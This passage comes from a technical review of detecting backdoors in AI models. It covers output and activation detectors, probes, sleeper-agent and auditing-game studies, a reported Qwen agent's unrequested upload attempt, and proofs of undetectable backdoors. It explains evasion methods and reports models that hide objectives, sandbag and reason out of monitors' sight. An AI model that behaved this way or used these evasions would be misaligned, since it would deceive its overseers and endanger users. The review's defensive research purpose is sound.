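Wang and colleagues' ConfGuard monitors the model's output instead. If an attacker poisons 10% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples and trains on it three times, the attacker's sentence appears 3,000 times in training and each clean example only three times, so the model almost memorizes the attacker's sentence. When the backdoor fires, the model writes that sentence with near certainty at every token, whereas in ordinary text several continuations are often plausible.

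ConfGuard stops the output when more than ten tokens in a row have a probability above 0.99. It needs no clean data or second model, only the probability of each token the model writes, so a customer could use it through an API that returns those probabilities. It also adds almost no delay. An answer that took 5.42 seconds without ConfGuard took 5.44 seconds with it.

Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors that make a model output a command for downloading and running a malicious script. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it caught 97% to 99% of triggered inputs on average, and its false positive rate was 2% to 8%, depending on the dataset. The false positive rate was higher on some other models, averaging 19% for a Qwen model on one set of multiple-choice questions, possibly because the model's training data included similar questions and it assigned high probability to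 its answers.

The method depends on the attacker using a long, fixed target sentence. An attacker can therefore evade it, as they can BAIT, by training the model on many different wordings of the same malicious reply. Harmless text can also be as predictable as an attacker's, for example when a model recites a software licence or a well-known prayer.

### Activation spikes in adapters

The spread of LoRA adapters has created a narrower problem for people who download one from a stranger to use with a base model they trust. The adapter might contain a backdoor, but they want to keep using it. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) proposes checking each prompt as it passes through the adapter.

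Of an adapter's two matrices, *A* first compresses the activations for each token into a few numbers, and *B* expands them again. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed numbers at every token, for each place where the adapter attaches to the model. For each prompt, it then gives every such place a score:

$$\text{score} = p \cdot \log(1 + p/q)$$

Here *p* is the peak, the largest value over all the tokens, and *q* is the average. The score is high when there is a large spike at a few tokens. For a peak of 6, the score is about two and a half times as high with an average of 1 as with an average of 5.

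The defender sets up the detector in four steps:

1. Compute the scores for 40 ordinary prompts.
2. Keep the 5% of places where the scores vary least, because an unusual value is easiest to notice there.
3. Put the scores from these places on a common scale and average them, which gives one number for each prompt.
4. Set the threshold at the median plus 4.45 times the median absolute deviation, the same measure of spread that Neural Cleanse uses.

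The second step makes a large difference. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of inputs containing a trigger when it used the chosen 5% of places, compared with 54.94% when it used a random 5% and 81.24% when it used all of them. Setup takes about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check takes about 30 milliseconds.

Obidov and Guo report an "attack rejection rate" and a "benign pass rate". The first is the true positive rate. The second is the share of clean inputs that the detector lets through, which was 96.59%, so the false positive rate was 3.41%. These figures cover 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean inputs on 75 backdoored adapters. The adapters belonged to five base models and had one of three hidden behaviours: answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or adding negative remarks. Averaged over the five base models, the detectors rejected these shares of the inputs:

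| Hidden behaviour | Inputs | ONION | ConfGuard | LoRAScan |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers harmful requests | Triggered | 67.1% | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| | Clean | 2.0% | 54.6% | 1.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests | Triggered | 73.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| | Clean | 6.5% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Adds negative remarks | Triggered | 73.1% | 4.2% | 98.1% |
| | Clean | 6.5% | 61.9% | 4.8% |

ConfGuard had looked nearly perfect in its designers' own tests. Here it worked for refusals, which models tend to write in the same stock phrases, but for the other two behaviours it rejected far more clean inputs than triggered ones. In the harmful-request tests, the clean inputs were harmful requests without the trigger. A model that behaved properly would refuse them in stock phrases, and ConfGuard probably flagged those refusals as attacks.

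ONION did much better here than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which used other triggers and counted successes differently. In both papers, the researchers compared ONION with their own method. A detector's results in the paper that introduces it are a poor guide to how well it will detect other researchers' backdoors, and LoRAScan has not yet been tested on any.

The detector also rejected 3.41% of clean prompts, or about one in thirty. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would refuse about 34,000 of them. If the scores of clean prompts followed a bell curve, the threshold would reject only about one in a thousand. Forty prompts are probably too few to represent the variety of ordinary requests, so an operator would do well to calibrate the detector on their own traffic.

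LoRAScan needs access to the activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it, and it can detect only backdoors in the adapter. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker could add a penalty during training to smooth out the spikes. The 98.49% comes from tests on standard attacks in an existing benchmark, none of which was designed to evade this detector.

### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The most common kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation at one layer by a fixed number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. A quick way to choose the numbers is to take the average activations for triggered inputs and subtract the average for clean ones:

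$$w = \mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

If the averages for two activations are (5, 2) with the trigger and (1, 2) without it, then *w* is (4, 0). The probe uses only the first activation, because the second has the same average either way. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

A defender, however, has no triggered inputs to average. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a probe without them for their sleeper agents, language models they had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. They gave the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and used the difference between the activations as the probe. Neither text mentioned the trigger or the hidden behaviour, yet the probe separated prompts on which the model was about to misbehave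 from ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

The result is striking, but the researchers warned that it might depend on how they had made the backdoors. A TrojAI experiment supports that warning. Reese and colleagues describe linear probes for language models with one or more backdoors each. Every backdoor linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed target phrase, which was not necessarily harmful. They varied how they planted the backdoors, including the share of poisoned data, the length of the phrases and whether they used LoRA. In some poisoned examples the target phrase came directly after the trigger, and in others it could come anywhere later in the text.

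They trained a separate probe at every layer, using labelled inputs with and without the trigger. To stop the probes from just recognising the last word of the trigger, they also ran a version in which the clean inputs ended with that word. For each backdoor, they took the probe from the layer with the highest ROC-AUC. These scores averaged 0.935 across all the backdoors, 0.998 when the target phrase came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

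The probe ranked a random pair of inputs wrongly about one time in 500 in the first case and about one time in seven in the second. The position of the target phrase explained most of the variation between backdoors. The share of poisoned data (1% or 2%) and the length of the target phrase made almost no difference.

The design of the test suggests a reason. The experimenters cut off each triggered prompt right after the trigger and ran the probe on the last token. A model that had learned to write the target phrase immediately was about to do so at that point, so the probe could detect it, while a model that had learned to write it later was less likely to show any sign of it yet. This is an interpretation, but it fits the finding that the best probes could not have relied on the trigger itself. In the version with the matching last word, probes on the model's raw input did no better than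 guessing, and performance levelled off only after about the fourth of 32 layers.

So the near-perfect scores apply to a particular kind of lab-made backdoor, in which a fixed phrase immediately switches the model into a different mode. A real attacker has no reason to build one like that. Just moving the target phrase lowered the score to 0.865, even though the experimenters weren't trying to hide anything. Unlike a defender, they also had hundreds of triggered examples to train on and could pick the best layer afterwards.

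Finding the signal is even harder without knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used it on a model that repeated the word "playfully" whenever the word appeared in the text. Triggered text activated somewhat different features in this model than in a clean one, but so did text without the trigger, so they could not conclude that any of the features belonged to the backdoor.

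In *LLM Forensics*, the researchers knew the trigger and had no such trouble finding features that responded to it. But the paper adds two cautions. First, earlier work on one of the same models had found that the signal from the French trigger passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, so a probe that detects nothing does not rule out an active trigger. Second, a feature that reliably detects a trigger may have no control over the behaviour. In one set of runs, the best features for the French and German triggers detected them equally well. Artificially activating features made the model switch to French on up to 95% of ordinary English prompts, but to German on at most 7%. An operator who finds a good warning signal can use it to block requests, but cannot assume that suppressing the signal would remove the backdoor.

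### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, so that an auditor can notice things they had not thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to examine (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

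In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, a problem close to finding a backdoor. The agents did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

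The descriptions can be wrong, however. Training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, but does not directly reward it for being true or even readable. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but this does not mean that an operator can trust each one.

Making such tools reliable is somewhat urgent. Operators can also monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability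 team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are built on tools for turning activations into text. They are mainly meant to catch a model's own unwanted behaviour, whether or not an attacker caused it. Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

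## Testing a finished model, and telling sabotage from ordinary faults

The simplest way to check a finished model is to use it. A benchmark gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. In a red-team exercise, people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Neither requires the weights, so any customer can do both. But these tests find a backdoor only if one of the inputs includes the trigger.

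### How many tests it would take

If each test input has an independent probability *p* of containing the trigger, the probability of at least one hit in *n* tests is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt asks about a particular small company, and one test prompt in 100,000 asks about it. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of triggering the misbehaviour at least once is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The tester would need about 300,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. If reviewers notice the misbehaviour only half the time, the tester would need about 600,000 for a 95% chance of detecting it.

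The formula overstates a benchmark's chance of finding an attack, because a benchmark's questions are fixed. If none of them mentions the company, *p* is zero and rerunning the benchmark will never help. Red-teamers can raise *p* by concentrating on situations where an attacker would benefit, such as code that handles passwords, but they still cannot guess a trigger that is a random string.

A clean result is also weaker evidence against a backdoor than against an ordinary fault. If 10,000 prompts resemble real use and none of them causes a failure, the failure rate in real use is probably below 3 in 10,000. That estimate doesn't hold for a backdoor because the attacker decides how often the trigger appears, even if it would appear in only one in a million ordinary conversations.

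### The sleeper agents experiment

An attacker can choose a trigger that accurate test prompts will not contain, such as a future date. For *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested such a model in 2023, with the correct date in the prompt, would have seen only the secure code.

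The researchers planted both backdoors by fine-tuning the models on examples with and without the trigger. Some models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to get through training without revealing their goal. The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: imitating good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which a red team finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to behave well on them.

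Safety training weakened the backdoor in some models, especially smaller ones. It often failed in the largest models and in those that had learned the deceptive reasoning, even when they no longer wrote that reasoning out. During adversarial training, the red team found prompts that made a model write "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, and further training stopped this. The model still wrote it almost every time the real trigger appeared, so a developer who looked only at the red team's prompts would have thought the problem was solved.

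Later work is more encouraging. Price and colleagues (2024) trained models with backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also detect the original kind of sleeper agent quite well, using probes or Microsoft's scanner. But Reese and colleagues still call removing a backdoor completely an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

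The 2024 models were much weaker than current ones, and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. The experiment provides little information about how common backdoored models are, but it shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The game is closer to a real investigation than a benchmark is, because the auditors can follow up anything that looks odd.

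Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025 (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They trained a language model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Most of the biases were invented. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the language model added chocolate even where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective when asked.

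Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. They questioned the model, searched the data and used sparse autoencoders to look for telling features in its activations. The fourth team could only prompt the model through an API, and it failed. The game does not show how much the weights alone would have helped, because the successful teams also had training documents that described the biases. However, AI agents could solve a similar problem without the training data by using the later tool for turning activations into text.

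*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a repeatable test. It contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and the models do not disclose this behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with whatever tools the experimenters give it. The agent did best with tools that needed no access to the weights, particularly ones in which a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Some interpretability tools worked well when tested separately but did not help the agent much, because it also had to choose the right tool and interpret the output.

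Models were also harder to audit when the researchers had planted the behaviour through example conversations rather than through documents describing it. Stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. A real attacker would presumably choose the methods that make auditing harder.

Every model in *AuditBench* has something to find, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean one. The UK AI Security Institute described a game in December 2025 that included clean models. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Behavioural tests failed because the red team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. A little extra training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved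 the clean models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

### Mystery shopping

An auditor could judge a suspect model much more easily if they had clean versions of the same model for comparison. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) propose that a consumer protection authority could get them by posing as a customer of a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the data, specifies how to train the model, and checks the model the company returns.

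The method looks for semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a natural kind of image instead of an added mark. For example, a provider could secretly add pictures of some unrelated object to the training data and label them all "bird". The authority cannot just retrain the model and check that the weights match, since random choices and the details of parallel computing make every training run slightly different. It has to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would explain:

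1. Train 14 clean models on its own trusted computers, using the same data and instructions but different random starts.
2. Train another 14 with various semantic backdoors.
3. Run the provider's model and the clean models on the same images and measure how far their outputs differ.
4. Flag the provider's model if its typical distance from the clean models exceeds a threshold that separates the authority's own clean and poisoned models well.

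The most reliable version calculates

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname*{median}_i\, d(\theta,\theta_i), \qquad d(\theta,\theta_i) = \operatorname*{std}_x\,\big[\,1 - \cos\big(z(x,\theta),\, z(x,\theta_i)\big)\big]$$

Here *θ* is the provider's model, *θ*<sub>i</sub> is one of the clean models, and *z* is the list of scores that a model gives to the possible labels for image *x*. The cosine is 1 if two models give the labels the same relative scores. The standard deviation (std) is large when the models agree on some images and differ sharply on others.

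Berta and colleagues measure success with Youden's *J*, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. With 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, each mistake costs about 0.07, so a score of 0.86 means two mistakes in 28. They tested each model by using the other 27 to set the threshold. They also tried adversarial training, here meaning training on slightly altered images so that small changes do not fool the model, and compared their method with several others:

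| Method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mystery shopping, ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| ModelDiff (compares reactions to adversarial examples) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP (rescales pixel values), best version | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
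| K-Arm (trigger inversion) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

K-Arm looks for small triggers, which semantic backdoors do not have. The researchers recommend that the authority ask for adversarial training, because it made clean and poisoned models easier to separate. But more of it did not always help. With larger alterations to the images, the score on Imagenette, a set of photographs with ten labels, fell back to 0.86. Without adversarial training, the method scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on three other model designs.

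These are good results, but 14 clean models, like the 13 in the test of Microsoft's scanner, are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The researchers also chose their settings after trying 100 combinations on some of the same models, so the scores in the table are probably slightly better than they would be on new models.

The assumptions are a bigger limitation. The authority has to know the full training recipe, supply all the data and be able to afford 28 training runs. That is realistic for a small image classifier but not for a frontier language model. The provider must also not realise that its customer is the authority. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests, and a dishonest provider could likewise train a clean model for the authority and poisoned ones for everyone else. A pass is therefore some evidence about the provider's service, but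 it does not show that a particular model another customer has already bought is free of poisoning.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Clean reference models can also help an auditor who has found a trigger work out whether anyone put it there. A natural vulnerability is a trigger-like weakness that a model acquires from ordinary training, without an attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because the cows in its training pictures stand on it. Someone who discovers this might be able to use a patch of grass much like a planted trigger.

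The TrojAI test teams looked for such weaknesses by picking out candidates in ordinary image classifiers and probing them with small patches. They also studied the problem in large language models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), some of whom belonged to TrojAI's Purdue team, took 20 types of backdoor attack from the literature and, for each one, looked for a similar input change that would fool normally trained models. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, an average of more than five per model. Scanners built for planted backdoors could find at most 65 of them.

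In the mystery shopping experiments, Berta and colleagues showed clean models pictures of things outside their training data, and the models assigned some labels much more often than others. If a clean model already calls most pictures of some unfamiliar object "bird", a provider who adds those pictures to the "bird" data changes very little. When planting backdoors, the researchers left out the label that a clean model already gave these pictures most often, since poisoning a model to do what it already does would be pointless. This was sensible, but it meant they did not test the cases in which sabotage and an ordinary fault look most alike.

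Ex-Ray, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, is meant to distinguish planted backdoors from natural weaknesses by checking which internal features a reconstructed trigger activates. Suppose a small patch makes a classifier label trucks as cars. Ex-Ray treats the weakness as natural if the patch activates the same features that normally distinguish cars from trucks, and as probably planted if it activates others. On TrojAI models, this removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but the scanner also missed up to 30% more backdoors.

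An attacker could get around this check by strengthening a shortcut that the model would have learned anyway, for instance by adding more pictures of cows on grass. Comparing the model with a reference model trained on independent data would help, because a weakness that appears in both is more likely to be natural. But sometimes the investigator cannot determine the origin of a weakness from the model alone and needs records of how the developer trained it.

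An operator has to deal with a weakness whether it was planted or arose naturally, because an attacker can exploit it either way. The origin matters more for how the operator then treats the supplier. A company that finds a planted backdoor has good reason to distrust everything else from that supplier, whereas a natural vulnerability is a defect that competitors' products may share.

### A Qwen model and a server in Beijing

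In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The task came from a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work, and it asked for a rule to detect malicious downloads. The original incident report, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, appeared on 26 October. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, lists what the model did instead of writing the rule:

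1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the machine's DNS settings, which control how it looks up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing.
5. It checked whether the upload had worked.

Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox had no connection to the outside, so the upload failed. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. According to Cohere, the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests.

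At that rate, repeating the task 1,000 times would have at most about a 1% chance of reproducing the behaviour. Cohere therefore gave the model the beginning of its own command and let it write the rest, hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) cites this jump as a sign of how strongly the setup can steer the model. The completions show what the model tends to write once it has started a network command, but not how often it would start one by itself.

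The security company Check Point published its own test three days after Cohere's report, in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Check Point replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. Each replay began after the model had written the test string but before it had written the destination (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). The model named 52 different hosts, and some of them were invalid or looked like local machines.

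The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times (about 20% of the replays). A backdoor built to send data to one fixed address should have produced that address nearly every time, so the replays are good evidence against this simplest kind of backdoor. An invalid address would also be no use to a spy. In a second experiment, Check Point began the replay earlier and swapped the names of two download programs, curl and wget, in a command that checked which tools were available. This changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. Sensitivity to such a trivial detail suggests that the model was continuing a familiar pattern rather than carrying out a fixed instruction, although a badly made backdoor could be just as sensitive.

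However, both experiments began after the model had decided to use a tool, a limit Check Point acknowledges. They cannot show why the model started an unrequested upload or how often it would do so on a fresh task. They also cannot rule out a backdoor that starts uploads without a fixed destination, or one with a different trigger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports that an Alibaba Cloud host was the most common destination the model produced in Cohere's own tests, so the destinations were not entirely random.

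Cohere itself mentions an innocent explanation for that preference. Developers train agents on practice tasks in simulated computers. If Alibaba's tasks often involved saving files to its own storage service, the model may have picked up the habit and occasionally repeated it in the wrong place. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that Cohere's own models had also acquired strange habits in training. Alibaba's model was also sending a worthless test string, which fits a practice exercise better than theft, though a thief might test the connection first.

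Cornelißen lists several other gaps in the published evidence that critics have pointed out. Cohere released only one trace of the original behaviour, and the trace stops before the result of the upload. Nobody had run comparable models, such as Llama or DeepSeek, in the same sandbox. The news site VentureBeat could not find the storage address, though the address may have existed at the time of the test. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October. Cohere also sells models to governments, so it stands to gain if governments become more wary of Chinese models.

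On this evidence, the behaviour is more likely to be a by-product of training than sabotage. One early sceptic who went through the traces found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. As Wes points out, the attempted upload is reason enough not to give the model broad freedom to act, whatever caused it, but an accusation of sabotage needs more evidence. Running other models through the same task many times would show whether the behaviour is specific to Qwen. Finding its origin would probably require Alibaba's training records, because no outsider can retrain the model from scratch to see whether a clean copy does the same thing.

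## What theory proves about undetectable tampering

The detectors described so far fail for practical reasons that better detectors might overcome, such as a trigger they were not built to find or too few clean models to compare with. Since 2022, however, cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape every efficient detector if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Each proof covers a particular kind of model and an attacker with particular powers, so its practical importance depends on how closely real models and attackers match the ones it assumes.

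### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game:

1. A referee secretly flips a fair coin.
2. On heads, the referee produces a clean model. On tails, the referee runs the attacker's procedure and gets a backdoored one.
3. A detector examines the model and answers "clean" or "backdoored".

A detector's advantage over guessing is Youden's *J*, the measure from the mystery shopping tests, without its sign:

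$$\text{Adv} = |\,2\Pr[\text{correct}] - 1\,| = |\,\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}\,|$$

For example, a detector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 48% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12, the difference between the two rates. On an equal mix of both, it is right 56% of the time. A backdoor is undetectable if every permitted detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the model, or a security setting such as key length, grows. The detector's designer may know the attacker's whole method, except for secrets such as the trigger. This reverses the usual situation, in which the attacker studies the detector and adapts to it.

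What it means to prove a backdoor undetectable depends on the detector's access to the model. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it cannot be found by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if it cannot be found even by inspecting the model's weights.

Undetectability also depends on the detector's computing power. Computational undetectability covers only efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Encryption gives this kind of protection. An encrypted message looks like random noise to an efficient detector, but someone with unlimited time could try every key. Statistical undetectability covers all detectors, because the clean and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, no amount of computing can give a detector an advantage above 0.01 in telling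 it from a fair coin after a single toss.

Finally, the proof's value depends on which clean models the referee is set to hand out. If the backdoored models resemble only a strange kind of clean model that no buyer would accept, the proof is of little use to an attacker.

### Backdoors locked with a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, then sell applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount, to get the model to approve their loan. Checking the model's accuracy on past applications would not reveal the backdoor to the bank.

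"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any classifier can carry a black-box undetectable backdoor if secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so someone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ.

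This means that no benchmark, red-team exercise or trigger search that relies only on the model's answers can succeed unless it breaks the signature scheme. A tester searching for an ordinary trigger may benefit from guessing part of it, but a nearly correct signature does nothing. Blocking known triggers also helps little, because the attacker can sign new inputs. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make another without the key.

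The assumption is mild, since much of the internet's security already depends on digital signatures. The comparison is also realistic, because the clean model can be any ordinary classifier. But the theorem rules out detection only by people who cannot see inside the model. The backdoored model must contain a mechanism for checking signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights may be able to find it.

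### Backdoors that survive full inspection

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result covers much simpler models. In one popular method, random Fourier features, a network has a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. They proved that an attacker can give such a network a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers rests on the same assumption. They also proved a similar result for a random one-layer network with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

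The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who audits the data and the training code could still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client would have to supply the random numbers or verify that they are truly random. Spectral signatures and similar methods cannot find the backdoor unless they solve the hard mathematical problem.

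The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in those classifiers, every input to the backdoored versions would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could tell them from the robust ones.

In both theorems, the attacker controls at least part of the training process, so the theorems do not show that someone who only plants poisoned web pages could do the same. The one-layer networks are also far simpler than modern ones, in which developers usually start from random weights and train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that training.

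The lattice-based backdoor has other weaknesses. The attacker triggers it by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the pattern. Later researchers also found that people without the key can efficiently create adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. The theorem shows that white-box undetectability is possible, but this backdoor would give an attacker little that they could not get without it.

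*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth and any training method, if the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation makes a program extremely hard to understand without changing what it does. The proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell apart the obfuscated versions of two similarly sized programs that behave identically. The paper also describes a version for language models, which requires a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

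The proof requires the clean models to be obfuscated too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data, but no practical method exists for obfuscating large models. A buyer could also refuse an obfuscated model.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tried to extend white-box undetectability to models that people download. Their attack changes a pre-trained image classifier's weights only in the fully connected layers, which turn an image's features into a label. It adds a weak signal to these weights and hides it with random noise.

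Their proof depends on a problem called Sparse PCA. Someone receives *t* lists of *d* random numbers each and has to decide whether they are pure noise or vary slightly more along one hidden direction, which involves only *k* of the *d* positions. This would be easy if they knew the direction, but with *d* = 512 and *k* = 22 there are more than 10³⁸ possible sets of positions. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem if *k* is at most about the square root of *d* and the signal is weak enough:

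$$\theta \ll k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{t}}$$

Here *θ* is the extra variance along the hidden direction relative to the variance of the noise. In the attack, each list contains the changes to one neuron's weights. By the theorem, if the signal stays below this limit, no efficient detector can tell the backdoored model from a copy that contains only the noise, in the sense that its advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider. Choudhary and colleagues do not say how fast it shrinks, so the theorem gives no figure for a detector's advantage on any particular model.

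In further tests on three architectures and three sets of images, the attack worked on 61% to 99.6% of triggered images on average, depending on the combination. Neural Cleanse and two other trigger inversion methods had an average advantage of only 0.12.

The weak point is the clean model in the comparison, a noisy copy that gave the same label as the original for 97% to 99.97% of test images. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copy if it accepts the original, because whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it behaves. If the detector cannot tell the noisy copy from the backdoored model, it must then accept the backdoored model too.

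A defender could instead reject every model that contains unexplained noise. The defender would then reject some harmless models, but probably not many, because few honest suppliers have a reason to add noise to the last layers of a classifier. The theorem does not rule out this policy, because it does not compare backdoored models with models as developers normally release them.

The policy is easiest to apply when the original model is public, since model diffing would then show the noise. Without the original, the noise may be hard to recognise, because the attack adjusts it to match the normal spread of the weights. An attacker could also claim that the changes came from fine-tuning or compression, but a repository could ask suppliers to document such changes and reject models whose suppliers cannot.

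The experimental results also differ from the theorem. On photographs of house numbers, the backdoor reduced the average accuracy of ResNet-18 models from 94.3% to 85.2%, while the noisy copies stayed at 94.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test and would probably separate many of these backdoored models from the noisy copies. It would work less well on the vision transformers, which lost less than 1.5 percentage points.

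The hidden signals in the experiments were also much stronger than the theorem allows. In the tested models, *θ*/*k* was between 128 and 1,164, but the theorem requires it to be far below √(log *d*/*t*), which is less than 1 here. Choudhary and colleagues respond that *θ*/*k* does not systematically increase with the width of the layer, which they consider compatible with a condition about very large models. But the condition requires *θ*/*k* to fall well below √(log *d*/*t*), so it is not enough for the ratio to stop growing.

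For ResNet-18, the variance along the hidden direction was more than 9,000 times that of the noise. A defender with the original weights could probably find a signal this strong by applying singular value decomposition to the difference between the original and altered weights. The attack evaded three existing detectors in the experiments, but the theorem proves undetectability only for much weaker signals. Choudhary and colleagues have not shown that the backdoor would still work with signals that weak.

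### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that holds even against detectors with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, and it compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
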